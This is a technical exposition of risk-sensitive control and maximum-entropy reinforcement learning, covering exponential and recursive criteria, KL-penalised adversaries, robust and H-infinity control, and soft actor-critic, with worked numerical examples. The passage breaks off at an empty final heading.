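For computation, Zhang and colleagues tabulate values over states and the shrinking risk parameters η, δη, δ²η and so on. Their near-optimal policies vary over the first N steps and are stationary afterwards, and N grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

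### The recursive criterion

Another way to combine discounting with risk aversion is to move the discount factor outside the logarithm:

V(x) = min_u [c(x, u) + (δ/η) log Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) exp(ηV(x′))].

The same η now applies at every step. According to *A Note on a New Class of Recursive Utilities* (Asienkiewicz and Jaśkiewicz, 2017), Weil first studied these preferences, and Hansen and Sargent then used them for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. In the repeated example, the controller compares 4.157 with 4 each time and chooses the safe option.

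Asienkiewicz and Jaśkiewicz prove that, under standard continuity conditions and with bounded rewards, the equation has exactly one bounded solution and a stationary policy is optimal. The key step uses the shift property. If two candidate value functions differ by at most ε in every state, their log-averages also differ by at most ε, and discounting reduces this bound to δε. Applying the equation repeatedly therefore shrinks the difference between any two starting guesses to zero.

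Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use an example from Jaquette to compare the criteria. Every other period, a decision-maker chooses between two gambles on rewards. One is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the other is worth 1 with probability 0.9 or 5 with probability 0.1. The discount factor is one half and the risk parameter is 1. A risk-neutral decision-maker always takes the 0-or-4 gamble, which has the higher mean. Under the exponential criterion on the total discounted reward, the best policy is to take the 1-or-5 gamble the first time and the 0-or-4 gamble from then on. Under the recursive criterion, the best policy is to take the 1-or-5 gamble every time.

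The recursive criterion depends on when the uncertainty is resolved as well as on the distribution of the total discounted cost, so it is not the certainty equivalent of that total. Suppose the only possible cost is 10, due at step 10 with probability 0.3. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the discounted total is 3.49 or 0. The exponential criterion on the total gives 1.18, no matter when the outcome becomes known. The recursive criterion gives 1.19 if the outcome becomes known in the first transition, and 1.45 if it becomes known in the last transition before the cost is due. A controller with this criterion would accept an extra cost of about a quarter of a unit to learn the outcome early, even if it could do nothing with the information.

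Whether that is a drawback depends on the criterion's purpose. Economists use recursive preferences because they partly separate aversion to risk from willingness to shift consumption over time, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz list applications to household savings and insurance dividends. The dependence on timing is harder to justify for a controller that has to limit the spread of an actual total. The same survey lists stock control and airline ticket sales among the applications of the exponential criterion to the total. Learning theorists also use the recursive form, as in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Without discounting, the recursive criterion and the exponential criterion applied to the total coincide.

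### Average cost over a long run

A controller that runs indefinitely without discounting can minimise its cost per step instead. The exponential version of this is the limit of

(1/(ηT)) log E[exp(η(c_0 + … + c_{T−1}))]

as T grows. Fix a stationary policy, so that the cost c(x) and the transition probabilities p(x′|x) depend only on the state, and form the matrix with entries

M(x, x′) = exp(ηc(x)) p(x′|x).

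Each backward step of the multiplicative recursion multiplies by M. Suppose the process can get from any state to any other and does not move in a fixed cycle. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, M then has a positive eigenvalue λ larger in absolute value than all the others, and the average of the exponentials grows like λ^T. The cost per step is therefore (1/η) log λ.

To choose the policy as well, let J be the lowest cost per step and v(x) the relative disadvantage of starting in x. The optimality equation is

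J + v(x) = min_u [c(x, u) + (1/η) log Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) exp(ηv(x′))].

With λ = exp(ηJ), h(x) = exp(ηv(x)) and η positive, this becomes an eigenvalue problem with a minimum inside it:

λh(x) = min_u exp(ηc(x, u)) Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) h(x′).

The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* give the equation in exponential form. If a solution exists, the minimising action in each state defines an optimal policy. That policy is stationary because there is no discounting to shrink η. Howard and Matheson treated the finite case in 1972. In *Ergodic Risk-sensitive control*, Biswas and Borkar (2023) survey extensions to infinite state spaces and continuous time.

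Unlike the ordinary average, the eigenvalue depends on how costs are correlated over time. Consider a machine that costs 10 per step when it is broken and nothing when it works. If it is broken with probability 0.3 at each step, independently of the past, then at η = 0.1 the exponential cost per step is 4.16. Suppose instead that a working machine breaks with probability 0.03 and a broken one recovers with probability 0.07. It is still broken 30 per cent of the time, so the ordinary average is still 3, but breakdowns last longer and the exponential cost per step rises to 9.29.

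A state that the process eventually leaves for good can still dominate the criterion. Suppose that the process starts in a state that costs 10 per step, leaves it with probability 0.1 at each step, and incurs no cost afterwards. The ordinary long-run average is zero. After T steps, the process is still in the first state with probability 0.9^T, and in that case exp(ηC) is exp(10ηT). If η is above about 0.0105, the product of the two grows with T, and the risk-sensitive cost per step is 10 + (log 0.9)/η, or 8.95 at η = 0.1. It is zero if the process starts in the zero-cost state, so no single J applies to both starting states. Howard and Matheson ruled out such cases by assuming that every stationary policy lets the process move between all states. For more general models, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz report that existence proofs usually also require η to be small enough.

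Bäuerle and Rieder show that for convex power utility functions, under suitable recurrence conditions, the lowest long-run average cost equals the risk-neutral one. As T grows, the cost per step settles near its mean, and the probability of a large deviation shrinks exponentially. A power of the total cost grows too slowly to offset this, but exp(ηC) also grows exponentially with T, so large deviations still affect the exponential criterion.

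## The worst-case reading: an adversary who alters the dynamics

A controller with a positive η acts as a risk-neutral controller would if it faced an adversary. The adversary may replace the model's probabilities with others that raise the average cost, but it incurs a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two distributions. The adversary is a mathematical device that shows which model errors a risk-averse controller guards against.

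### The variational formula

For positive η,

ρ_η(C) = max_q { E_q[C] − (1/η) D(q‖p) },

where p is the model's distribution over outcomes, q is any alternative distribution, and E_q is the average under q. Probability theorists usually name this formula after Donsker and Varadhan. Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, gives a short proof that needs little more than the fact that a KL divergence is never negative.

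The proof starts from the tilted distribution, which gives an outcome ω the probability

q*(ω) = p(ω) exp(ηC(ω)) / E_p[exp(ηC)].

The logarithm of the denominator is ηρ_η(C), so log(q*/p) = ηC − ηρ_η(C), and therefore C = ρ_η(C) + (1/η) log(q*/p). Now average both sides under q, and write log(q*/p) as log(q/p) − log(q/q*). The result is

E_q[C] − (1/η) D(q‖p) = ρ_η(C) − (1/η) D(q‖q*).

The right-hand side is largest when q = q*, because the last divergence is then zero, and its value there is ρ_η(C).

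For the gamble in the running example, these are some of the adversary's options at η = 0.1:

| Chance of the bad outcome | Average cost | KL charge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.500 | 5.00 | 0.87 | 4.13 |
| 0.538 | 5.38 | 1.22 | 4.157 |
| 0.700 | 7.00 | 3.39 | 3.61 |
| 1.000 | 10.00 | 12.04 | −2.04 |

The adversary does best with the tilted distribution, which gives the bad outcome a probability of 0.538. The expected cost minus the KL penalty is then 4.157, the gamble's risk-adjusted cost. Small departures from the model incur little penalty because the KL divergence is flat near p, but making the bad outcome certain adds more to the penalty than to the expected cost.

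For a normally distributed cost with mean m and variance σ², tilting moves the mean to m + ησ² and leaves the variance unchanged. Subtracting the charge of ησ²/2 gives m + ησ²/2, the "mean plus η/2 times variance" found earlier. The adversary therefore raises the average cost by twice as much as the criterion rises, because the charge offsets half of the increase. The ratio is also roughly two for the gamble, where the average rises by 2.38 and the criterion by 1.16.

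For negative η the maximum becomes a minimum:

ρ_η(C) = min_q { E_q[C] + (1/|η|) D(q‖p) }.

The second player is now a helper. At η = −0.1 it lowers the chance of the bad outcome from 0.30 to 0.136. The average cost falls to 1.36, the charge adds 0.74, and the total is 2.10, as before. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, give both forms, with a risk parameter λ that equals −η. (The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* print an infimum and a plus sign for a positive parameter, where the formula needs a supremum and a minus sign.)

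Other convex risk measures also have adversaries, but with different penalties. For the average cost in the worst half of cases, the adversary can change probabilities without penalty but can at most double any of them. It raises the probability of the gamble's bad outcome from 0.3 to 0.6, which gives a value of 6.

### An adversary at every step

The risk-sensitive Bellman equation contains a log-average-exponential over next states. Replacing it with the variational formula gives

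Q_t(x, u) = c_t(x, u) + max_q { Σ_{x′} q(x′) V_{t+1}(x′) − (1/η) D(q‖p(·|x, u)) },

V_t(x) = min_u Q_t(x, u).

This is the equation of a game in which the controller picks an action and the adversary, having seen it, picks the distribution of the next state. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) uses the same substitution to show that robust control with a KL penalty reduces to risk-sensitive preferences. The adversary's best choice is the tilted dynamics,

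q*(x′|x, u) ∝ p(x′|x, u) exp(ηV_{t+1}(x′)),

which make the states with high remaining cost more likely.

The KL divergence between two distributions over whole trajectories is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the trajectories of the first distribution. An adversary that alters one transition at a time therefore incurs the same penalty as one that alters the distribution of trajectories all at once. In the earlier two-step problem, the controller incurred a cost of 1 and then had an even chance of facing the choice between the gamble and the safe cost of 4. The adversary raises that chance to 0.599. The average cost becomes 3.39, the penalty is 0.20, and the value is 3.20, as before. If the choice arises, the controller takes the safe cost, which is certain, so the adversary has no probabilities to alter at that step.

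The adversary can do much more harm over a long run when costs persist. The machine with long breakdowns, for example, costs 10 per step when broken and has an exponential cost per step of 9.29 at η = 0.1. Under the tilted dynamics, a working machine breaks with probability 0.62 instead of 0.03 and a broken one recovers with probability 0.0014 instead of 0.07, so the machine is broken 99.8 per cent of the time. The average cost is 9.98 per step and the charge is only 0.69. Keeping the machine broken adds little to the charge because the model already gives a broken machine a 93 per cent chance of staying broken at the next step.

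*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) uses this to bound the true average cost. That cost is no higher than the average cost under the tilted dynamics if the true dynamics diverge from the model by no more than the tilted dynamics do, measured by long-run KL divergence per step. For the machine, the allowed divergence is 0.069 per step and the bound is 9.98, which is nearly worthless because no dynamics can cost more than 10 per step.

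### Outcomes that the model rules out

If q gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under p, the KL divergence is infinite. The adversary can therefore only reweight outcomes that are already possible under the model.

Suppose the "safe" action in fact fails one time in a thousand and then costs 100 instead of 4. If the model includes this possibility, the action's risk-adjusted cost at η = 0.1 is 31.6, because the adversary raises the chance of failure from 0.001 to 0.937, and the controller chooses the gamble instead. If the model leaves the failure out, the safe action's risk-adjusted cost is 4 at every η, so raising η cannot make the controller avoid it.

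In continuous systems, the adversary can similarly push directly only on the variables to which the model adds noise. Gaussian noise gives every value some probability density, so the adversary can push a noisy variable any distance, though larger pushes incur a larger penalty.

### A price or a budget

Robust control often gives the adversary a budget instead of a price. The controller then wants a low average cost under every q with D(q‖p) ≤ r. The two versions are closely related. By the variational formula, every q and every positive η satisfy

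E_q[C] ≤ ρ_η(C) + D(q‖p)/η,

so the worst average cost within the budget is at most ρ_η(C) + r/η. Petersen proves, for costs that the adversary could otherwise drive up without limit, that the lowest of these bounds is exact:

max { E_q[C] : D(q‖p) ≤ r } = min_{η>0} { ρ_η(C) + r/η }.

For the gamble with a budget of 0.122, the bound is 6.00 at η = 0.05, 5.38 at η = 0.1 and 5.96 at η = 0.2. The bound at η = 0.1 is the lowest of the three, and it is exact because a budget of 0.122 is just enough for the adversary to raise the chance of the bad outcome to 0.538.

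To solve a control problem with a budget, one can therefore solve a risk-sensitive problem for each η and search for the η that gives the lowest total. *RAT iLQR* (2020) builds a controller this way, solving the risk-sensitive problem in an inner loop and searching over η in an outer loop. *Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty* (2024) points out that the budget determines the risk parameter in the robust problem, whereas in risk-sensitive control the parameter is fixed in advance. For this reason, Bhole and colleagues call risk sensitivity a "soft" form of the robust problem.

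A fixed penalty rate and a fixed budget can lead to different decisions. With a budget of 0.03, the adversary can raise the chance of the bad outcome above 0.4, so the gamble's worst average cost exceeds 4 and the controller plays safe. With a penalty and η = 0.08, the adversary raises the chance to 0.488 and the average cost to 4.88. The controller still gambles, because it subtracts the penalty of 0.97 and compares the resulting 3.91 with 4.

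A KL budget can also allow the adversary more than the real uncertainty warrants. Petersen's example has a standard normal variable z, a cost of z²/2 and a budget of 1/2. If the only real uncertainty is that the mean may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, every possibility fits within the budget and the worst average cost is 1. But the same budget lets the adversary raise the average cost to 1.573 by leaving the mean at zero and increasing the variance from 1 to about 3.15.

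### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

The game has an explicit solution when the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. For example, with one variable and one step, the next state is x′ = x + u + w, where the noise w has mean zero and variance W. The cost is Ru²/2 + P(x′)²/2, and the next state without noise is m = x + u.

Suppose that the adversary shifts the mean of the noise by d. The KL divergence is d²/(2W), so the adversary maximises

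P(m + d)²/2 − d²/(2ηW).

Setting the derivative to zero gives d = ηWPm/(1 − ηWP), and the maximum is P̃m²/2, where

P̃ = P/(1 − ηWP).

The full tilted distribution is also wider, with variance W/(1 − ηWP), but this adds the same amount to the cost whatever the controller does. The controller therefore minimises Ru²/2 + P̃(x + u)²/2, and its best action is

u = −P̃x/(R + P̃).

Risk aversion thus has the same effect on the action as a higher penalty on the next state. With P = W = R = 1:

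| η | P̃ | Gain (u divided by x) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.667 | −0.400 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.500 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.667 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −0.909 |
| 1 | none | none |

At η = 0.5 and x = 1, the controller moves the state to 1/3, and the adversary pushes it back to 2/3. If the controller used the risk-neutral gain of −1/2, it would move the state to 1/2, and the adversary would push it back to 1.

The gain depends on the noise. At η = 0.5, halving W changes it from −0.667 to −0.571, and with no noise it is −0.5 for every η. In the risk-neutral problem, the best action is the same as if there were no noise, a property called certainty equivalence. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, showed that certainty equivalence fails for exponential costs, although the optimal controller is still linear. Jacobson also showed that the same controllers solve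 two quadratic games. The noncooperative game corresponds to the adversary at positive η, and the cooperative game corresponds to the helper at negative η.

*Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (Whittle, 1981) recovered a modified form of certainty equivalence. The controller can still replace the noise with a single value and solve a deterministic problem, but that value is the adversary's d instead of zero. *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents* (Vitale, 2013) extends this method to discounted costs and applies it to economics. A risk-averse central bank follows a more aggressive interest-rate rule than a risk-neutral one, and inflation is less volatile. A risk-averse monopolist produces more than a risk-neutral one, accepting lower average profits in exchange for steadier ones. Both results match the table above, where a more risk-averse controller acts more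 forcefully.

### The general recursion

With several variables and many steps, the dynamics are x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, and W is the covariance matrix of the noise. The step cost is (xᵀQx + uᵀRu)/2, and the terminal cost is xᵀQ_T x/2. Stanford's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, a set of lecture slides, derives the solution by induction. The value function is xᵀP_t x/2 plus a constant, and starting from P_T = Q_T,

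P̃_{t+1} = P_{t+1} + ηP_{t+1}(W⁻¹ − ηP_{t+1})⁻¹P_{t+1},

K_t = −(R + BᵀP̃_{t+1}B)⁻¹BᵀP̃_{t+1}A,

P_t = Q + K_tᵀRK_t + (A + BK_t)ᵀP̃_{t+1}(A + BK_t).

The optimal action is u_t = K_t x_t. The first line accounts for the adversary's move, and the last two are the ordinary Riccati recursion of linear-quadratic control with P̃ in place of P. As η goes to zero, P̃ tends to P and the recursion reduces to the ordinary one.

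The slides apply this to a chain of connected variables with noise. The cost penalizes the control inputs and the last variable's final distance from zero. For controllers designed with three values of η, the table gives the mean and standard deviation of the total cost, along with the exponential criterion evaluated at two values of η.

| η in the design | Mean | Standard deviation | Criterion at 1.25 | Criterion at 2.00 |
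|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.320 | 0.387 | 0.511 | 1.062 |
| 1.25 | 0.335 | 0.354 | 0.474 | 0.792 |
| 2.00 | 0.386 | 0.348 | 0.510 | 0.735 |

(For the last mean the slides also print 0.3885, in a column that should repeat it, so one of the two figures is a misprint.)

The first increase in η gives a good trade-off by the usual measures, raising the mean by about 5 per cent and lowering the standard deviation by about 8 per cent. The second raises the mean by another 15 per cent and lowers the standard deviation by only 2 per cent. Its benefit is mostly in the rare high costs, which have a large weight in the criterion at 2.00 but a small one in the standard deviation. At 1.25, the most cautious controller does hardly better than the risk-neutral one.

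These figures assume that the model is correct. Petersen tests a robust controller that receives only noisy measurements of a system whose dynamics contain an unknown constant between −1 and 1. *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints* (Petersen, James and Dupuis, 2000) introduced the uncertainty scheme used in the test, in which the KL budget can grow with the size of chosen signals in the system, here the control input. The budget fixes the risk parameter at 1/1.17, or about 0.85. The standard risk-neutral controller does slightly better when the unknown constant is zero, as the nominal model assumes, but the robust controller does much better over the whole range. The test uses a single simulated system, chosen to illustrate the method.

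### Breakdown

In the one-step example, P̃ goes to infinity as η approaches 1, and for η ≥ 1 the exponential criterion is infinite for every policy. Stanford's slides call this "neurotic breakdown". In the general recursion, it happens as soon as W⁻¹ − ηP_{t+1} is not positive definite at some step.

The adversary's gain from a shift d grows like Pd²/2, and its charge grows like d²/(2ηW). If ηWP is above 1, the gain grows faster than the charge, so the adversary increases d without limit. The criterion is then infinite, as it was for the insurance claim, because the square of a normal variable also has a tail that shrinks only exponentially.

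A longer horizon lowers the η at which the breakdown occurs. If the example has a second step, with a cost of x²/2 on the state in between, the largest usable η falls from 1 to 0.586, and it falls towards 0.5 as the horizon grows. A controller with η = 0.6 therefore has a one-step policy of finite cost, with a gain of −0.714, but no such two-step policy.

The limit on η also depends on whether the controller can react to disturbances. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives an exact test for control sequences fixed in advance. The total cost is a quadratic function of all the noise terms, which are independent with variance σ². If λ is the largest eigenvalue of that function's matrix, the criterion is undefined when ησ²λ exceeds 1. In the two-step example, λ is 2.618, so the limit for a fixed plan is η = 0.382. The limit rises to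 0.586 if the controller sees the first disturbance before choosing its second action.

### H-infinity control

H-infinity control treats the disturbance as an arbitrary sequence, without a probability model, and aims to limit how much the system can amplify it. The H-infinity norm of a controlled system is the largest possible ratio of the size of the output to the size of the disturbance. Size is the square root of a sum of squares, and the squares of the output add up to xᵀQx + uᵀRu. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) contrasts H-infinity control, which considers the worst case, with the exponential criterion, which assumes a probability model and a degree of risk aversion.

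*Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) restates a 1988 result of Glover and Doyle for the long-run cost per step. With the noise scaled to unit variance, a linear controller has a finite exponential cost only if it stabilises the system and keeps the H-infinity norm below 1/√η. Requiring a finite exponential cost therefore also limits how much the controlled system can amplify disturbances.

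The scalar example, with Q = R = W = 1 and an unlimited horizon, gives these figures:

| η in the design | Gain | H-infinity norm | Exponential cost is finite up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.618 | 1.90 | η = 0.276 |
| 0.25 | −0.758 | 1.65 | η = 0.365 |
| 0.4 | −0.884 | 1.51 | η = 0.439 |
| towards 0.5 | towards −1 | towards 1.41 | η = 0.5 |

A lower norm protects against errors in the dynamics as well as outside disturbances. By the small-gain theorem, if an unmodelled, stable effect feeds the output back into the disturbance, the system stays stable as long as the effect's gain is below the reciprocal of the norm. The risk-neutral controller in the table tolerates a gain of up to 0.53, and the one designed with η = 0.4 tolerates up to 0.66.

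The exponential cost barely indicates that the limit is near. For the risk-neutral controller, the cost per step rises from 0.81 at η = 0 to 1.74 just before η = 0.276, and then becomes infinite. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that the cost can also stay finite as a gain approaches the edge of the permitted set. An algorithm that adjusts the gain to lower the cost can therefore leave the set, unless it is designed not to.

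Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* that, over a finite horizon and with matching parameters, the same gains solve the exponential problem, the problem of keeping amplification below 1/√η, and a zero-sum game between the controller and the disturbance. The largest usable η corresponds to the lowest achievable amplification. Above that η, no controller that acts on the state can keep amplification below 1/√η. They caution that the controller at that limit can be too sensitive to modelling errors for practical use, so designers usually accept somewhat higher amplification.

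The noise can vanish without changing the controller. In the scalar formula, η and W appear only as the product ηW, so the gain stays the same if W shrinks towards zero while η grows to keep ηW constant. The limit is a deterministic game in which the adversary chooses the disturbance, with a quadratic penalty on its size. *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines* (Baras and James, 1997) proves a similar limit for systems with finitely many states, including those where the controller receives only an imperfect signal of the state. In its model, the probability of a disturbance falls exponentially with its size divided by the noise level, and the risk parameter rises as the noise level falls. The limiting game has the same form as nonlinear H-infinity control.

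## Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and the Boltzmann policy

A risk-sensitive controller has no reason to choose its actions at random, but maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the controller a bonus for doing so. The objective is to minimise

E[C] − α E[H(π(·|x_0)) + … + H(π(·|x_{T−1}))],

where C is the total cost and H(π(·|x)) is the entropy of the policy's choice in state x. Entropy is the average of −log π(u|x), so this is the same as adding α log π(u|x) to the cost of every step and minimising the average total. Rare actions become cheaper, which pulls the policy away from always taking the same one.

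### The best policy for one step

Suppose the controller is in state x and knows Q(x, u) for every action. It has to choose the probabilities π(u) that minimise

Σ_u π(u) Q(x, u) + α Σ_u π(u) log π(u).

Let Z = Σ_u exp(−Q(x, u)/α), and let π*(u) = exp(−Q(x, u)/α)/Z, which is the Boltzmann policy. Taking logarithms gives Q(x, u) = −α log π*(u) − α log Z, and putting this into the objective turns it into

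−α log Z + α D(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so the Boltzmann policy is the only optimal one and the minimum is −α log Z. The adversary's tilted distribution came from the same argument, applied to outcomes instead of actions.

In the running example, the safe action has Q = 4 and the gamble has Q = 3. At α = 1, the Boltzmann policy gambles with probability 0.731. Its average cost is 3.269 and its entropy is 0.582, so the objective is 3.269 − 0.582 = 2.687, which equals −log(exp(−4) + exp(−3)). This policy, like the risk-neutral controller's, would be the same if the gamble had a sure cost of 3.

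### The soft Bellman equation

With several steps, the controller works backward as before. Starting from V_T(x) = c_T(x), the soft Bellman equation is

Q_t(x, u) = c_t(x, u) + Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) V_{t+1}(x′),

V_t(x) = −α log Σ_u exp(−Q_t(x, u)/α),

and the optimal policy is π_t(u|x) = exp((V_t(x) − Q_t(x, u))/α). The first line is the ordinary one, with a plain average over next states. Only the minimum over actions has changed. If the controller first pays 1 and then has an even chance of facing the choice above, the value at the start is 1 + 0.5 × 2.687 = 2.34.

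V includes the entropy the controller expects to collect later, so the policy also favours states with many acceptable actions. Suppose one route leads to a state with a single action, which costs 3, and another leads to a state with ten actions that each cost 4. At α = 1 the second state has value 4 − log 10 = 1.70, and the controller takes the second route 79 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with the older practice of Boltzmann exploration, which randomises over actions at the current step without planning for later entropy. Boltzmann exploration would use the ordinary values of 3 and 4 and take the first route 73 per cent of the time.

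### The temperature and its price

| α | Chance of gambling | Average cost | Soft value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| towards 0 | towards 1 | towards 3 | towards 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 3.018 | 2.995 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 3.269 | 2.687 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 3.450 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 3.498 | −65.8 |

With n actions, V lies between min_u Q − α log n and min_u Q. *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) gives the matching bound for rewards. As α goes to zero, the bounds meet and the soft Bellman equation becomes the ordinary one. If several actions tie for the lowest Q, the policy in this limit tends to a uniform choice among them, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. As α grows, the policy tends to a uniform choice among all actions, and V falls without limit because of the entropy bonus.

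The average cost of the optimal policy never falls when α rises. To see why, take two temperatures α_1 < α_2, and let J_1 and J_2 be the expected costs of their optimal policies and H_1 and H_2 their total entropies. Each policy is optimal at its own temperature, so

J_1 − α_1 H_1 ≤ J_2 − α_1 H_2 and J_2 − α_2 H_2 ≤ J_1 − α_2 H_1.

Adding the two inequalities gives H_1 ≤ H_2, and the first then gives J_1 ≤ J_2. Pitis (2026) uses this argument in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* and also bounds the loss. With n actions and a discount factor δ, the policy's expected cost is at most α log n/(1 − δ) above the lowest possible. For ten actions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, this bound is 23 units of cost, so even a small temperature can add a large cost over a long run.

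Temperature and risk aversion have different effects in linear-quadratic control. In the one-step problem of the previous section, Q is quadratic in u, so the Boltzmann policy is a normal distribution. With P = R = 1, its mean is −x/2, the risk-neutral action, and its variance is α/2. This randomness adds α/2 to the expected cost. Raising α adds noise around the risk-neutral action, while raising η changes the action itself. Kim and Yang (2020), in *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations for Maximum Entropy Optimal Control*, prove the corresponding result in continuous time, where the policy's mean is again the standard optimal control.

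### A reference policy instead of uniform choice

An entropy bonus is a penalty for departing from uniform choice. Replacing the uniform distribution with some other reference policy π_ref gives the one-step objective

Σ_u π(u) Q(x, u) + α D(π‖π_ref(·|x)).

The same derivation works with Z = Σ_u π_ref(u|x) exp(−Q(x, u)/α), and *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, includes a proof in this form. The optimal policy and value are

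π*(u|x) = π_ref(u|x) exp(−Q(x, u)/α)/Z,

V(x) = −α log Σ_u π_ref(u|x) exp(−Q(x, u)/α).

This V is the exponential criterion with η = −1/α, applied to a random action from the reference policy. The controller acts as the helper from the negative-η case, but it can change only the probabilities of its own actions, not those of the environment.

With a uniform reference over n actions, V is higher than in the entropy version by α log n. This does not change the policy if every state has n actions and the number of steps is fixed. It does change the policy in the two-route example, where the state with ten equal actions now has value 4 instead of 1.70, and the controller takes the lower-cost route 73 per cent of the time.

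A reference policy can also correct for near-duplicate actions. Pitis considers eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases. The Boltzmann policy gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91 per cent. If the reference gave half its probability to the paraphrases and half to the remaining response, the resulting policy would do the same. Pitis suggests the nested logit model from economics, which groups similar actions before choosing among the groups. Levine (2018) points out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that a non-uniform reference needs no new theory, because it can be included in the reward. In cost terms, the controller adds −α log π_ref(u|x) to the cost of each step and keeps the ordinary entropy bonus.

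Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty has this form. The state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, the reference is the model before fine-tuning, and the cost is minus a score r from a reward model or an automatic check. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the optimal model gives each response its reference probability times exp(r/α), divided by a constant. At α = 1, one more point of score makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. Without the penalty, the optimal model would produce only its highest-scoring response, even if the scores were perfect. The penalty also keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Training may not reach this optimum, because common algorithms such as proximal policy optimization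 (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) optimise approximations to the objective (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026). If the action is a single token instead, the next state is the text so far with that token added, so the environment contributes no randomness.

A plain entropy bonus works less well for language models because they have so many actions. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a response of 1,000 tokens, the largest possible bonus is about 11,500α, while the reward for a correct answer might be 1. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves a bound on the lost reward that grows with the length of the response and the logarithm of the vocabulary size. In a synthetic test with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when fewer than five were. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization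 in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training with a plain bonus made the distribution of the first token nearly uniform and ranked many meaningless tokens near the top. *TRE* (2026) points out that even a small chance of such tokens adds up, because one error can invalidate the rest of a chain of reasoning. Shen counts entropy only among the most likely tokens and reports better results on mathematics benchmarks. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites strong results both with and without an entropy bonus.

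### Soft Q-learning

Soft Q-learning solves the soft Bellman equation from observed transitions. After taking action u in state x, paying c and arriving in x′, the controller moves its estimate of Q(x, u) a small way towards

c + δV(x′), with V(x′) = −α log Σ_{u′} exp(−Q(x′, u′)/α).

As α goes to zero, this becomes ordinary Q-learning, as *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) notes. Because the average over next states is linear, a single observed next state gives an unbiased target. The risk-sensitive equation takes the logarithm of an average, so a target computed from a single sample is biased.

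If the model is known, the controller can update the whole table of Q values at once. With discounting, repeated updates converge to a single solution, for the same reason as with the recursive risk-sensitive criterion.

For continuous actions, the sum over actions becomes an integral that is hard to compute, and sampling actions from the Boltzmann policy is also hard. Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) represent Q with a neural network, estimate the integral from sampled actions, and train a second network to sample approximately from the Boltzmann policy.

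### Soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic avoids the integral by training a policy network, the actor, alongside the Q network, the critic. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) derives the algorithm from soft policy iteration, which alternates two steps.

The first evaluates the current policy. The critic's target for Q(x, u) is

c + δ[Q(x′, u′) + α log π(u′|x′)],

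where the algorithm samples u′ from the current policy. The bracket is, on average, that policy's soft value in x′. The second step improves the policy by moving it towards the Boltzmann distribution for the current Q values. It adjusts the actor to lower the average of

α log π(u|x) + Q(x, u),

which equals α times the KL divergence from the Boltzmann distribution plus a constant. The actor therefore never needs Z. With finitely many actions and exact calculations, alternating the two steps converges to the best policy in whatever class the actor can represent. With neural networks, the algorithm takes small gradient steps instead and has no such guarantee.

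The algorithm is off-policy, so it can learn from transitions collected under earlier policies. It stores these transitions and reuses them many times, which reduces the new data it needs. It also trains two critics and uses the higher of their cost estimates to offset the tendency to underestimate costs.

The 2018 version adjusts the temperature α automatically. The user sets a target entropy, and the algorithm raises α when the policy's average entropy is below the target and lowers it when it is above. This replaces a fixed weight on entropy with a required amount of entropy, much as a robust control problem can place a limit on the adversary instead of a penalty. In the experiments, a small four-legged robot learned to walk from about two hours of real-world practice. The algorithm also outperformed PPO and other methods on the harder simulated tasks.

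### How the entropy bonus can mislead

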